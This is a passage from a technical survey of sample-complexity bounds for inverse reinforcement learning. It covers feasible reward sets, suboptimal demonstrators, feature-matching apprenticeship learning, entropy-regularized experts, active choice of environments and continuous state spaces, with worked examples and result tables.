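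This certainty adds a term to the sample size that contains H⁶ divided by the smallest probability with which the exploring policy visits a state-action pair on the expert's path. For a horizon of 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a smallest probability of 1%, the added term is about 20 times the original one, ignoring constants.

Lazzati and colleagues also prove what they call "a bitter lesson" about data from the expert alone. Under every reward in the inner set, the expert's action must have at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because the data can't rule out that another action leads to exactly the same next states, in which case only the immediate reward distinguishes the two. Suppose an expert takes two steps to reach a treasure. An untried door might lead there in one, so the data can't confirm that the obvious reward, given for being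 at the treasure, is compatible with the expert's behavior. Exploring the other actions solves the problem.

| Setting | Growth with n | Growth with H | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, one given pair of rewards | n | 1/(1 − γ)⁴ instead | Single queries |
| Simulator, all rewards | n² | H³ | Single queries |
| Exploration, all rewards | n² | H⁴ | Episodes |
| Fixed data with coefficient C | n² | H⁴ | Episodes |
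| Fixed data, inner and outer sets (IRLO) | n² | H⁴ | Episodes |

All five grow as 1/ε², but ε measures a different distance in nearly every row, so the table shows only growth rates. Lazzati and colleagues wrote in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) that no existing algorithm for the feasible set could handle large state spaces.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

All these methods assume an optimal expert, but Kim and colleagues drop that assumption in their 2026 paper. They consider several demonstrators, each with a declared upper limit on how far its return falls short of the best possible. A reward is compatible with a demonstrator if, under that reward, no policy beats the demonstrator by more than this limit. The condition is linear in the reward and an auxiliary value function, so a linear program can intersect the sets of compatible rewards for all demonstrators.

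Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the intersection, and it removes no correct reward as long as the declared limits are true. Kim and colleagues bound how suboptimal the unseen optimal policy can be under any reward that remains. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and actions about as often as the optimal policy does. Another requires that, for every wrong reward, some demonstrator is close to its limit under a correct reward and would exceed that limit under the wrong one. This can hold even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, so ten mediocre demonstrators with different skills can be more informative than ten with the same skill.

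They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one case, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others'. The table gives the suboptimality of the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps, where 0 is best. The baseline is a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all demonstrations.

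| Demonstrators and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most informative because no demonstrator there is close to optimal. However, the score can't rule out a constant reward, which would get a perfect 0. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing the one under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the most. This rule is a further assumption, and the theorems about the set don't depend on it.

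Their other experiment does penalize constant rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The model scored the correct solution higher than one with at most one error in 64% of comparisons when trained on one demonstrator and 75% when trained on all five. A constant reward would score 50%, and the maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32%.

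The theory treats each demonstrator's visit frequencies as known, so it does not give a sample size. It also requires the declared limits, which users rarely know. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them gradually while monitoring performance on held-out data.

### What a user can do with the estimate

To train an agent, a user has to pick one reward from the estimated set. A small Hausdorff distance guarantees that this reward is close to some feasible reward, which may not be the expert's.

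In the two-state example, suppose the learner estimates the probabilities of reaching state 1 as 0.92 and 0.08 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, and picks the reward with V = (1, 0) and no penalties. Every entry of this reward is within 0.01 of a feasible reward. But action 2 gives 0.42 more immediate reward than action 1, and under the true probabilities it lowers future value by only 0.40. An agent trained on this reward therefore always takes action 2, the opposite of what the expert does. This choice makes almost no difference under the learned reward, but if the expert's actual reward is 0.55 in state 1 and −0.45 in state 2, it reduces the agent's value in state 1 from 1 to 0.2.

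More data would not solve this, because even with the exact transitions, the reward without penalties is in the feasible set and leaves the agent indifferent between the two actions. PIRLO's inner set has the same weakness, since it contains the zero reward. The general version of Komanduru and Honorio's margin-based theorem avoids this weakness by guaranteeing strict optimality.

A user of the feasible set can get the same assurance by picking a reward with large enough penalties. If each entry of that reward is within ε of its counterpart in the reward with the same V and ζ under the true transitions, the errors can change the difference between two Q-values by at most 2Hε, or 2ε/(1 − γ) with discounting. Any penalty above this bound keeps the expert's action strictly best. In the example, ε = 0.01 and the bound is 0.04, so a penalty of 0.4 is large enough.

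When the reward may depend on the action, the user can set the penalties freely. For a state-only reward, the transitions determine the penalties, and if the reward has an L1 norm of 1, the smallest penalty is at most γβ. This limit shrinks with β, and the accuracy needed for a strictly valid state-only reward again depends on the margin.

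## How many demonstrations are needed when the reward is a weighted sum of known features?

The sample sizes so far grow with the number of states n, because the reward in each state is a separate unknown. Often, though, we know which features the reward depends on but not how much each one counts, as with a driver who cares about collisions, lanes and speed. If the reward is a weighted sum of p known features, R(i) = w·φ(i), only the p weights in w are unknown. The samples are now N expert trajectories, and if the learner already knows the transitions, the number it needs depends on p, not n.

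### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that a policy's value is linear in the weights. Let μ(π) be the vector of feature expectations, which lists the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The value of π, averaged over starting states, is then w·μ(π). For any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the policy π and the expert's policy π_E satisfy

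|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖₂.

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε therefore performs nearly as well as the expert under every such reward. This includes the expert's own reward, which the learner doesn't need to identify.

The algorithm builds a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to ε, which takes at most order p log p rounds for fixed ε and γ. The learner then mixes the listed policies by picking one at random before it starts and following it throughout.

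The output is a policy, not a valid reward. Each policy in the mixture is optimal for different weights, and the mixture may not be optimal for any of them. It can also behave differently from the expert. Suppose an expert switches between the right and middle lanes every few seconds. If the features record only the lane, an apprentice who tosses a coin before each trip and then stays in one lane has almost the same feature expectations. However, the guarantee doesn't require the expert to be optimal, and it doesn't depend on a margin β.

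Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated highway with 15 features and two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced every style. The learned weights mostly made sense (collisions got a negative weight for the careful driver and a positive one for the reckless driver), but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

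### From p log p to log p

The learner has to estimate μ(π_E) by averaging over N trajectories. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, the average for one feature is off by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2Nt²(1 − γ)²). Abbeel and Ng allow a Euclidean error of ε/2 in the whole vector and leave the other half of ε for the algorithm. Since p errors of size t can add up to a Euclidean error of √p·t, each feature has to be accurate to ε/(2√p), which requires

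N ≥ (2p/(ε(1 − γ))²) ln(2p/δ).

One of their tests used a grid of 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. With γ = 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100. For ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 100,000 trajectories. This number would be the same if each region had a million cells. In the experiment, a few trajectories were enough to come close to the expert's performance.

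Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, published in 2007, need only

N ≥ (2/(ε′(1 − γ))²) ln(2p/δ),

where ε′ is at most a third of ε. For the 64-feature grid, this is about 14,000 trajectories. Because of the third, the formula beats the earlier one only when there are more than nine features.

The factor p disappears because of how the error is measured, not because of game theory. The weights have an L1 norm of at most 1, so an error in the feature expectations changes the value by no more than the largest error in any single feature. Abbeel and Ng instead use the Euclidean norm of the error, which can be √p times larger. If only this step is changed and their algorithm is kept, each feature has to be accurate to ε/2 instead of ε/(2√p). By this report's calculation, the requirement then drops to (2/(ε(1 − γ))²) ln(2p/δ), or about 1,600 trajectories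 for the grid. The calculation assumes that some mixture of policies has exactly the estimated feature expectations, which is also the case that Abbeel and Ng prove in full. Syed and Schapire write that they believe their lower sample size applies to the earlier algorithm. The requirement grows only logarithmically with p because every trajectory provides data on all p features, so extra features only make it more likely that at least one of the averages is inaccurate.

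Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert. Their algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning, repeatedly shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice is doing badly. It needs order log p rounds instead of p log p, which saves computation because each round requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

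The game-based method can also outperform the expert. The opponent may choose only non-negative weights, so the user must know whether more of each feature is good or bad. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, the apprentice is then guaranteed to do better than the expert by a fixed amount, minus ε. In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire used an expert who drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behavior. The game-based method drove at medium speed with no collisions and stayed on the road. It achieved the same figures without an expert, so the good driving came from the signs of the features and not from the demonstrations. A user who doesn't know the sign of a feature can include the feature and its negative, but the method then goes back to imitating the expert.

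The error in value can also grow when the features don't fit the reward exactly. If the best weights miss the true reward by up to 0.01 in each state, the error in value can increase by 2 when γ = 0.99, because the reward errors accumulate along the trajectory.

### Known transitions

Both methods assume that the learner knows the transitions exactly, because it needs them to compute optimal policies and their feature expectations. Komanduru and Honorio's learner has to sample the transitions instead.

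Syed and Schapire sketch a method that works without known transition probabilities. The learner estimates transitions from the demonstrations, but only for the states and actions the expert visits often, and treats all others as leading to a dead end. This keeps the learner close to what the expert did, so it never needs to know where the expert's untried actions lead. These estimates are enough to find a good policy, but not to compute the advantage vectors. The number of trajectories needed grows as n³|A|/ε³, up to constants and logarithms. For the 128 × 128 grid with four actions, n³|A| alone is about 18 trillion. The independence from n therefore applies only to the number of demonstrations, and only when a model of the environment is already available.

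### What an expert's mistakes reveal

An optimal expert reveals only the signs of differences in value, while an entropy-regularized expert's mistakes also show their size. Such an expert maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to λ times the entropy of its choices. If π(a|i) is the probability that it takes action a in state i, then

Q(i, a) − Q(i, b) = λ ln(π(a|i)/π(b|i)),

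where the Q-values include future bonuses. Doubling both λ and the reward would leave the expert's behaviour unchanged, so the learner has to know λ.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 makes the gap between the two actions' values 0.4. At λ = 0.4, the expert takes action 1 in 73% of cases. If the reward in state 1 were 2, that share would be 88%. An optimal expert would always take action 1 with either reward.

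The amount of information in each choice depends on the temperature. The table gives the approximate number of choices a learner must observe to estimate the difference between the two rewards with a standard error of 0.1. These numbers were calculated for this report from the usual formula for the variance of log odds.

| Temperature λ | Share of choices that are action 1 | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
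| 4 | 52.5% | 40,000 |
| 0.4 | 73% | 510 |
| 0.17 | 91% | 230 |
| 0.04 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

A very random expert's choices barely depend on the reward, and a nearly perfect expert almost never makes the mistakes that show how large the gap is. The most informative expert in this example errs about once in eleven choices. At λ = 0.04, the expert errs about once in 22,000 choices, so the last figure is only a rough guide.

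### Recovering the weights

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour work out how many demonstrations by such an expert are enough to estimate all p weights. Trajectories have H steps, there is no discount, and the features may depend on the action. For given weights w, let J*(w) be the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve, including the entropy bonus, and let φ̂ be the average feature total in the demonstrations. The estimate minimizes

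L(w) = J*(w) − w·φ̂.

The loss measures how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible behaviour under w, apart from a term that doesn't depend on w. It's called a min-max loss because it contains a maximum over policies and the learner minimizes it over weights.

The slope of L at w is the difference between the feature totals of the optimal policy for w and those of the demonstrations. At the minimum these totals match, unless a limit on the size of the weights prevents it. This is feature matching again, and it still uses only p averages of the data. But the matching policy is now optimal for a single set of weights, and those weights are unique if every change in them would change the expert's behaviour.

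Maximum likelihood instead chooses the weights that make the observed actions most probable. With unlimited data, this is equivalent to minimizing L, because L is then λ times the negative log-likelihood. With finite data, the two methods are still equivalent if transitions are deterministic. If transitions are random, the losses differ by a term that measures how much better or worse than expected the states the expert reached were. This term averages out in the long run but not in a finite sample. L is always convex, so any local minimum is a global one, but the extra term can make the negative log-likelihood non-convex. In a two-step example with random transitions, the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 for one reward, 1.48 for another and 1.64 halfway between them, which is impossible for a convex function.

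### Why the error falls as 1/N

The excess loss is the amount by which L at the estimate exceeds its minimum under unlimited data. Earlier analyses multiplied the size of the weights by the error in the feature averages, which is of order 1/√N, and so showed that the excess loss falls as 1/√N. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also use the curvature of the loss to show that it falls as 1/N. Near its minimum, L is approximately quadratic, so an error in the averages shifts the estimated weights by a proportional amount, and the excess loss grows with the square of that shift. A hundred times as many demonstrations therefore reduce the excess loss by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

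To make this rigorous, they prove that the curvature can't change too abruptly as the weights change. Once N is large enough for the estimate to lie in the bowl, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖²_C ≤ constant × (p* ln(1/δ)/N + a term that falls as 1/N²).

Here w* is the best set of weights, C is the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*, and the squared norm is (ŵ − w*)ᵀC(ŵ − w*). The effective dimension p* equals λp if transitions are deterministic and some weights reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. If no weights do, the theorem still holds, but the estimate approaches the weights that imitate the expert most closely.

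The excess loss is λ times the excess KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. In the deterministic case, this divergence falls as p/N. The unsquared error in the weights falls only as 1/√N, as in the two-state table, where halving the standard error takes four times as many choices. For an arbitrary reward in the class, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also bounds the performance gap between expert and learner at order 1/√N, plus a term for the entropy bonus. At λ = 0 this term disappears, which leaves the kind of guarantee Abbeel and Ng had.

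### The horizon and the temperature

In the deterministic case with an expert who fits the model, the leading term contains no H. Random transitions add to p*, because they make the feature totals noisier without revealing anything about the expert's preferences. The horizon also affects how many demonstrations the learner needs before the theorem applies. Let B be the largest possible feature total along a trajectory and κ the smallest eigenvalue of C, which is the curvature in the flattest direction. The main requirement is that N be at least of order

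- B²p/(λκ) with deterministic transitions and an expert who fits the model,
- H²B²p*/(λ²κ) in general,

times ln(1/δ). B usually grows with H too, since a longer trajectory has more steps on which to accumulate features.

The bound λp/N shrinks as the expert becomes less random, but this is consistent with the table because C also changes with λ. Suppose the expert chooses between two options with feature values 1 and 0, and the weight is 0.4. If the expert picks the first option with probability q, the curvature is q(1 − q)/λ. At λ = 0.04 this is about 0.001, so the loss is nearly flat and an error that is small in the norm above can be a large error in the weight. The preliminary requirement also grows as λ falls. By this report's calculation, using the constants from the proof and δ = 0.05, it is about 1,500 demonstrations at λ = 0.4 and 6.5 million at λ = 0.04. A second version of the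 theorem has no such requirement, but its bound is larger by factors that grow with the possible size of the weights divided by λ.

### No method does better in the deterministic case

The matching lower bound uses Fano's inequality. Around any set of weights, there are at least 8ᵖ alternatives that are far enough apart to count as different answers but produce very similar demonstrations. Identifying the right one takes 3p bits of information, and the alternatives are spaced so that N trajectories supply at most p/4 bits. Therefore, for all sufficiently large N, every estimator has a squared error of at least a constant times λp/N with probability at least one half for some weights in the neighbourhood. The bound is local, so it holds even if the learner already knows the weights approximately.

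Upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and the expert behaves as the model assumes. With random transitions, there may be a gap between them. Maximum likelihood would probably close this gap, since its effective dimension doesn't include the noise from the transitions, but its loss is then not convex. It is an open question whether any method is both statistically optimal and fast to compute, even for small finite problems.

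### Continuous states and actions

These results do not depend on the number of states, and the proofs do not need it to be finite. They cover practically any continuous state or action space with bounded features, even if the expert does not visit every part of it. The margin-based theorem solves a different problem, so this wider coverage is not a direct improvement on it. Here the learner knows the transitions and needs no basis functions to approximate them, but it must be able to compute J*(w) and the corresponding policy. In a continuous space that is a hard control problem, and the theorem does not bound the computation needed to solve it.

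Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the expert's actions, is sometimes a better use of the demonstrations than IRL. It achieves the same p/N rate when p features describe the policy, and it needs no model of the environment. IRL has the advantage when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated. In driving, for example, a few reward weights on collisions and lanes can produce different manoeuvres in every traffic situation, and a direct description of the policy would have to list them.

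### What stays hidden

The theorem requires κ to be positive. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, changing the weights in that direction doesn't alter the expert's behaviour, so no number of demonstrations can reveal the change. Such changes combine potential shaping with changes to the reward in states the expert never visits. If the expert takes every action with positive probability, those are only the states that no policy can reach.

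The flat directions are the same for all weights, so before collecting any data, a user can find them by computing the curvature at w = 0, where the expert would act completely at random. The learner can then drop any flat directions and estimate the rest.

Dropping a hidden direction is harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same. The shaping term Φ(i) − γPₐ(i)Φ contains these probabilities, so a change to the reward that doesn't affect behavior in one environment can affect it in another. In the two-state example, the reward with V = (1, 0) and no penalties is pure shaping, so an entropy-regularized expert behaves as if there were no reward. If the environment changes so that both actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, action 2's extra immediate reward of 0.4 no longer offsets a lower expected future value. At λ = 0.4, an agent with this reward then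 chooses action 2 in 73% of cases, while an agent with zero reward chooses each action half the time.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

In the same example, watching the expert in the second environment would tell the two rewards apart. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment for each demonstration from a finite list. The environments share states, actions and reward but have different transitions, which the learner knows. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change the friction or mass of an object, while every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

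The learner first goes through the list of environments in order until its estimate of the reward is reliable. After that, it always picks the environment that would add the most information in directions where its estimate is uncertain, with information measured as curvature summed over the demonstrations so far. The goal is a reward that works in every environment on the list, so Villin and colleagues measure how much an agent trained on the estimated reward loses in the worst environment. They calculate this loss under the expert's reward and include the entropy bonus.

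Let u be the number of directions of the weights that the listed environments can reveal, individually or together. With deterministic transitions, the worst-case loss after the warm-up is at most of order λu²/N, up to logarithms, if the warm-up uses no more than half the demonstrations and the batches in each round aren't too large. The number of environments, E, doesn't appear in this bound. Repeatedly cycling through the whole list has a guarantee of order λuE/N, so active choice has the better guarantee when E exceeds u. An environment that isn't on the list may have a further loss that more demonstrations can't remove, if its optimal behaviour depends on directions that the listed environments don't reveal.

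The warm-up grows steeply with the horizon H because the required information contains a factor of H⁴. For H = 10, u = 10, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and features of length at most 1 at each step, the theorem's guarantee applies only after at least two million demonstrations, even if every environment is as informative as possible (calculated here).

Villin and colleagues used 100 demonstrations in their experiments. In one set of experiments, the learner could choose from a list of ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. They then tested the result in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, for lists whose environments all differed from each other by about the same amount and for lists in which some environments were similar and others were unlike the rest.

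| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Choosing environments actively helps most when the list is uneven, because taking turns wastes demonstrations on environments that reveal the same thing. The bottom two rows show that a reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment did worse in new environments than a simple copy of the expert's policy, so the usual argument for learning rewards, that they transfer better than policies, does not always hold.

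In another test, the learner chose among 100 random mazes with up to three goals. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that taking turns reached with 100. The active learner often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other cells are worth the same.

These guarantees cover finite state spaces and assume that the learner knows the expert's temperature. If the assumed temperature is wrong, the bounds still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert appears at that temperature.

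## How is the finite bound carried over to a continuous state space?

Komanduru and Honorio's learner estimates a separate row of transition probabilities for each state. In a continuous state space, there are infinitely many rows, and a learner that samples states at random will never draw the same state twice. It can infer something about states it hasn't visited only if the transition probabilities change gradually across the state space.

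Dexter, Bello and Honorio (NeurIPS 2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, write each transition density as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, estimate the weights, and solve nearly the same linear program as in the finite case. Earlier methods for continuous states modelled the reward with, for example, a Gaussian process or a neural network, and had no guarantees.

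A state s is now a number between −1 and 1. The number of actions is still finite, and the reward depends only on the state. The learner has a generative model and already knows the expert's policy, which the paper assumes is action 1 in every state. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) list this full knowledge of the policy as a limitation of the approach.

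### Transition densities as matrices

Let Pₐ(s′|s) be the probability density of the next state s′ after action a in state s. The basis functions φ₁, φ₂, … are orthonormal, which means that the square of each integrates to 1 over the interval and the product of any two different ones integrates to 0. The main example is the trigonometric basis 1/√2, sin πs, cos πs, sin 2πs, cos 2πs and so on. (The paper uses 1 as the constant function, but its square integrates to 2.) The central assumption is that every transition density has the form

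Pₐ(s′|s) = Σᵢⱼ φᵢ(s′) Zₐ(i, j) φⱼ(s).

The coefficients Zₐ(i, j) form an infinite matrix Zₐ, which replaces the transition matrix. To get the density after two steps, one multiplies two such sums and integrates over the state in between. Because the basis is orthonormal, all but the matching terms integrate to zero, and the result has the product of the two coefficient matrices as its coefficient matrix. The density after r steps of the expert's policy therefore has the coefficient matrix Z₁ʳ.

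The reward is a sum of the same functions, R(s) = Σⱼ αⱼφⱼ(s), with coefficient vector α. Dexter and colleagues prove that any part of a reward that can't be written as such a sum has no effect on expected future rewards, so it can't affect which policy is optimal.

Let φ(s) be the vector of all basis functions at s. The expected reward after r steps of the expert's policy is then α·Z₁ʳφ(s), and one can repeat the finite derivation with these expressions. The advantage vector becomes

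F(s, a) = Fₐφ(s), where Fₐ = Σᵣ γʳ Z₁ʳ(Z₁ − Zₐ), summed from r = 0.

The expert's policy is strictly optimal exactly when α·F(s, a) > 0 for every state s and every action a other than 1. The problem is β-separable, for β > 0, if some α with L1 norm 1 makes all these products at least β. The norm applies to the coefficients rather than the values of the reward, so β now also depends on the choice of basis.

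| Finite states | States in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|
| Reward vector R with n entries | Coefficient vector α |
| Transition matrix Pₐ | Coefficient matrix Zₐ |
| n(\|A\| − 1) inequalities | One inequality for each s and each a ≠ 1 |
| Rows of Pₐ sum to 1 | Absolute values in each row of Zₐ sum to at most Δ |
| n states | K basis functions kept |

A small example, constructed here, needs only three basis functions. Action 1 tends to take the agent to the middle of the interval, wherever it starts, with density ½ + 0.4 cos πs′. Action 2 has density ½ − (0.2 + 0.2 cos πs) cos πs′. From the middle it tends to take the agent to the ends, and from the ends it takes the agent anywhere with equal probability. The expert always takes action 1. Working through the definitions gives

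F(s, 2) = (0, 0, 0.6 + 0.2 cos πs)

for any discount factor. The reward cos πs, which is highest in the middle, has α = (0, 0, 1), and its product with the advantage vector ranges from 0.8 in the middle to 0.4 at the ends. No other reward of norm 1 does better at the ends, so β = 0.4.

### Estimating the coefficients

The first algorithm estimates Zₐ for one action. It draws m starting states uniformly from the interval, samples one next state from each, and computes

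Ẑₐ(i, j) = (2/m) Σ φᵢ(s′)φⱼ(s)

for i and j up to K, with the sum over the m sampled transitions. It sets all other coefficients to zero. The 2 makes up for the uniform density, which is ½ on an interval of length 2. On average, each estimate equals the true coefficient. In the example, the coefficient that links cos πs′ to the constant function is √2 times the expected value of cos πs′, so the learner estimates it by averaging cos πs′ over the next states it has seen.

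Each transition contributes to all K² coefficients at once, whereas in the finite problem it contributes to only one row.

### A linear program on a grid

From the estimated matrices, the second algorithm computes F̂ₐ for each action. It can't impose infinitely many inequalities, so it places ⌈2/c⌉ grid states at a spacing of c and solves

minimise ‖α‖₁ subject to α·F̂ₐφ(s) ≥ 1 for every grid state s and every action a ≠ 1.

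This is Komanduru and Honorio's program with coefficients in place of rewards. It has K unknowns and about 2(|A| − 1)/c constraints. The product could still fall below zero between grid states, so the analysis limits how fast it can change by assuming that every entry of Fₐφ′(s), where φ′ contains the derivatives of the basis functions, is less than ρ in absolute value. For a reward of norm 1, the product then changes by less than ρ times the distance between two states. In the example, its slope is at most 0.2π, so any ρ above 0.63 is enough.

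Dexter and colleagues chose a grid because bounds on a function's minimum that use only its coefficients are usually loose, and tighter bounds require solving a kind of optimisation problem that takes more computation.

### From sampling error to a valid reward

The proof bounds four errors in turn. It measures matrix errors by the row-sum norm ‖·‖∞, the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

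The first is sampling error. Each term 2φᵢ(s′)φⱼ(s) lies between −2 and 2 if the basis functions never exceed 1 in absolute value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate of one coefficient is then off by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−mt²/8). A row contains K estimated coefficients, so the proof requires each of them to be accurate to ε/K. Adding up the failure probabilities of all K² coefficients gives

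m ≥ (8K²/ε²) ln(2K²/δ).

The number of samples required depends on the condition that the basis functions stay below 1. The paper also suggests Legendre polynomials as a basis, but the K-th normalised polynomial reaches √(K − ½) at the ends of the interval. With this basis, the same argument would require at least order K⁴ samples.

The coefficients that the algorithm sets to zero cause a truncation error, which only a larger K can reduce, not more data. If the truncation error is also at most ε, the total error in Ẑₐ is at most 2ε.

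Next, errors spread through the powers of Z₁. Let e be the total error in the coefficient matrices, and let Δ bound the row-sum norm of both the true and the estimated matrices. The error in the r-th power is then at most reΔʳ⁻¹, and summing over all powers with their discounts gives

‖F̂ₐ − Fₐ‖∞ ≤ 2e/(1 − γΔ)².

The finite bound has nearly the same form, with 1 − γ in place of 1 − γΔ, because each row of a transition matrix sums to 1. In the continuous case, the coefficients can be negative, so their absolute values can sum to more than 1. The series converges in this norm only if γΔ is below 1.

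Last comes the grid. If ε now denotes the error in F̂ₐ, the finite argument shows that the recovered coefficients have a norm of at most 1/(β − ε) and that their true products at the grid states are at least 1 − ε/(β − ε). Between grid states, the product can fall by at most cρ/(β − ε). It therefore stays positive everywhere if

ε < (β − cρ)/2.

As the grid becomes finer, this approaches β/2, the value in the finite case. The proof also uses more grid states than it needs, since it allows a distance of c to the nearest grid state, while ⌈2/c⌉ evenly placed states put every state within c/2 of one.

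### Theorem 6

Combining the four bounds gives the main theorem of Dexter and colleagues. Suppose the problem is β-separable, β is larger than cρ, and for every action

- (i) ‖Fₐφ′(s)‖∞ < ρ for all s (for a ≠ 1),
- (ii) ‖Zₐ‖∞ ≤ Δ < 1/(2γ),
- (iii) the coefficients outside the first K rows and columns have a row-sum norm of at most ((β − cρ)/8)(½ − γΔ)².

With probability at least 1 − δ, the program then returns a reward under which the expert's policy is strictly optimal, provided the number of sampled transitions for each action is at least

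m ≥ max{32, 512/((β − cρ)²(½ − γΔ)⁴)} · K² ln(2K²|A|/δ).

For fixed γ, Δ and |A|, this is of order K² log(K/δ)/(β − cρ)².

In the example, Δ is 1. For γ = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and a grid spacing of 0.1, the theorem requires about 33 million transitions per action. At γ = 0.4 it requires 2.7 billion, and for γ ≥ 0.5 it gives no guarantee, even though the advantage vectors are the same for every γ.

Much of this growth is avoidable. The proof allows the norm of Ẑₐ to exceed Δ by 1/(2γ), which produces the 2 in condition (ii), but the theorem already requires Ẑₐ to be far more accurate than that. Using the actual error relaxes condition (ii) to Δ < 1/γ and, for small β, changes the factor (½ − γΔ)⁴ to roughly (1 − γΔ)⁴. By this calculation, which isn't in the paper, the bound at γ = 0.4 drops from 2.7 billion transitions to about 2 million, and the example has a guarantee for every γ below 1.

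The grid requires computing time but no additional samples, because the learner can evaluate F̂ₐφ(s) at any state once it has the coefficients. For their simplest results, Dexter and colleagues choose c so that cρ = β/2. A much finer grid would bring β − cρ close to β and reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of nearly four.

### Why K² takes the place of n²

Both proofs bound the total absolute error in a row by the row's length times its largest absolute error, so the sample size includes a factor of the length squared. The length is n in the finite proof and K in the continuous one.

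Dexter and colleagues describe their continuous bound, K² log K, as matching the finite bound, n² log n, but the finite formula leaves out the samples needed to reach every state, which add at least another factor of n. The continuous bound has no such hidden factor, because trigonometric functions extend over the whole interval and every transition helps to estimate all of them. The continuous bound would not hold for a basis that divides the interval into K cells, with one function per cell. To be orthonormal, these functions would need a height of √(K/2), which breaks the assumption that they stay below 1.

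One of the two factors of K also seems to be avoidable, by an argument like the column-by-column one for finite states. The linear program uses F̂ₐ only through its products with φ(s) at the grid states. Each entry of (Ẑₐ − Zₐ)φ(s) is the error of a single sample average (plus truncation error), and with the trigonometric basis the averaged terms have a variance of about K at most. By Bernstein's inequality, roughly 2K/t² samples, times a logarithm, keep this error below t. The powers of Z₁ add one more product of the same kind, between the error in Ẑ₁ and the fixed vector Fₐφ(s). For fixed γ and Δ, the requirement worked out here is of order

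K/(β − cρ)² + K²,

again times a logarithm. The K² is still there because the rows of Ẑₐ must not add up to too much, but it no longer comes with a factor of 1/β².

### Smoothness and the margin determine K

In a finite problem, n is given. In the continuous case, condition (iii) leaves the user little freedom to choose K, since the omitted coefficients must add up to less than a small multiple of β − cρ. A problem with a smaller margin therefore needs more basis functions as well as more accurate estimates. *inverse RL* (2026), an overview of sample-complexity results, lists the continuous bound as n² log n, where n is the number of basis functions. This expression alone does not show the part of the dependence on β that enters through n.

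How fast K has to grow depends on how fast the coefficients shrink. Suppose that |Zₐ(i, j)| ≤ B/(i³j³) for some constant B. The coefficients left out of any of the first K rows then add up to at most

B Σ 1/j³ < B/(2K²), summed over j > K,

and later rows add up to even less. Condition (iii) holds if this is at most ((β − cρ)/8)(½ − γΔ)², so it is enough that

K ≥ 2√B / ((½ − γΔ)√(β − cρ)).

With cρ = β/2, K grows as β^(−1/2). The factor K² in Theorem 6 contributes 1/β and the accuracy requirement contributes 1/β², so the number of samples is of order β⁻³ log(1/(βδ)). Halving the margin β multiplies the number of samples by about eight, compared with four in a finite problem of fixed size.

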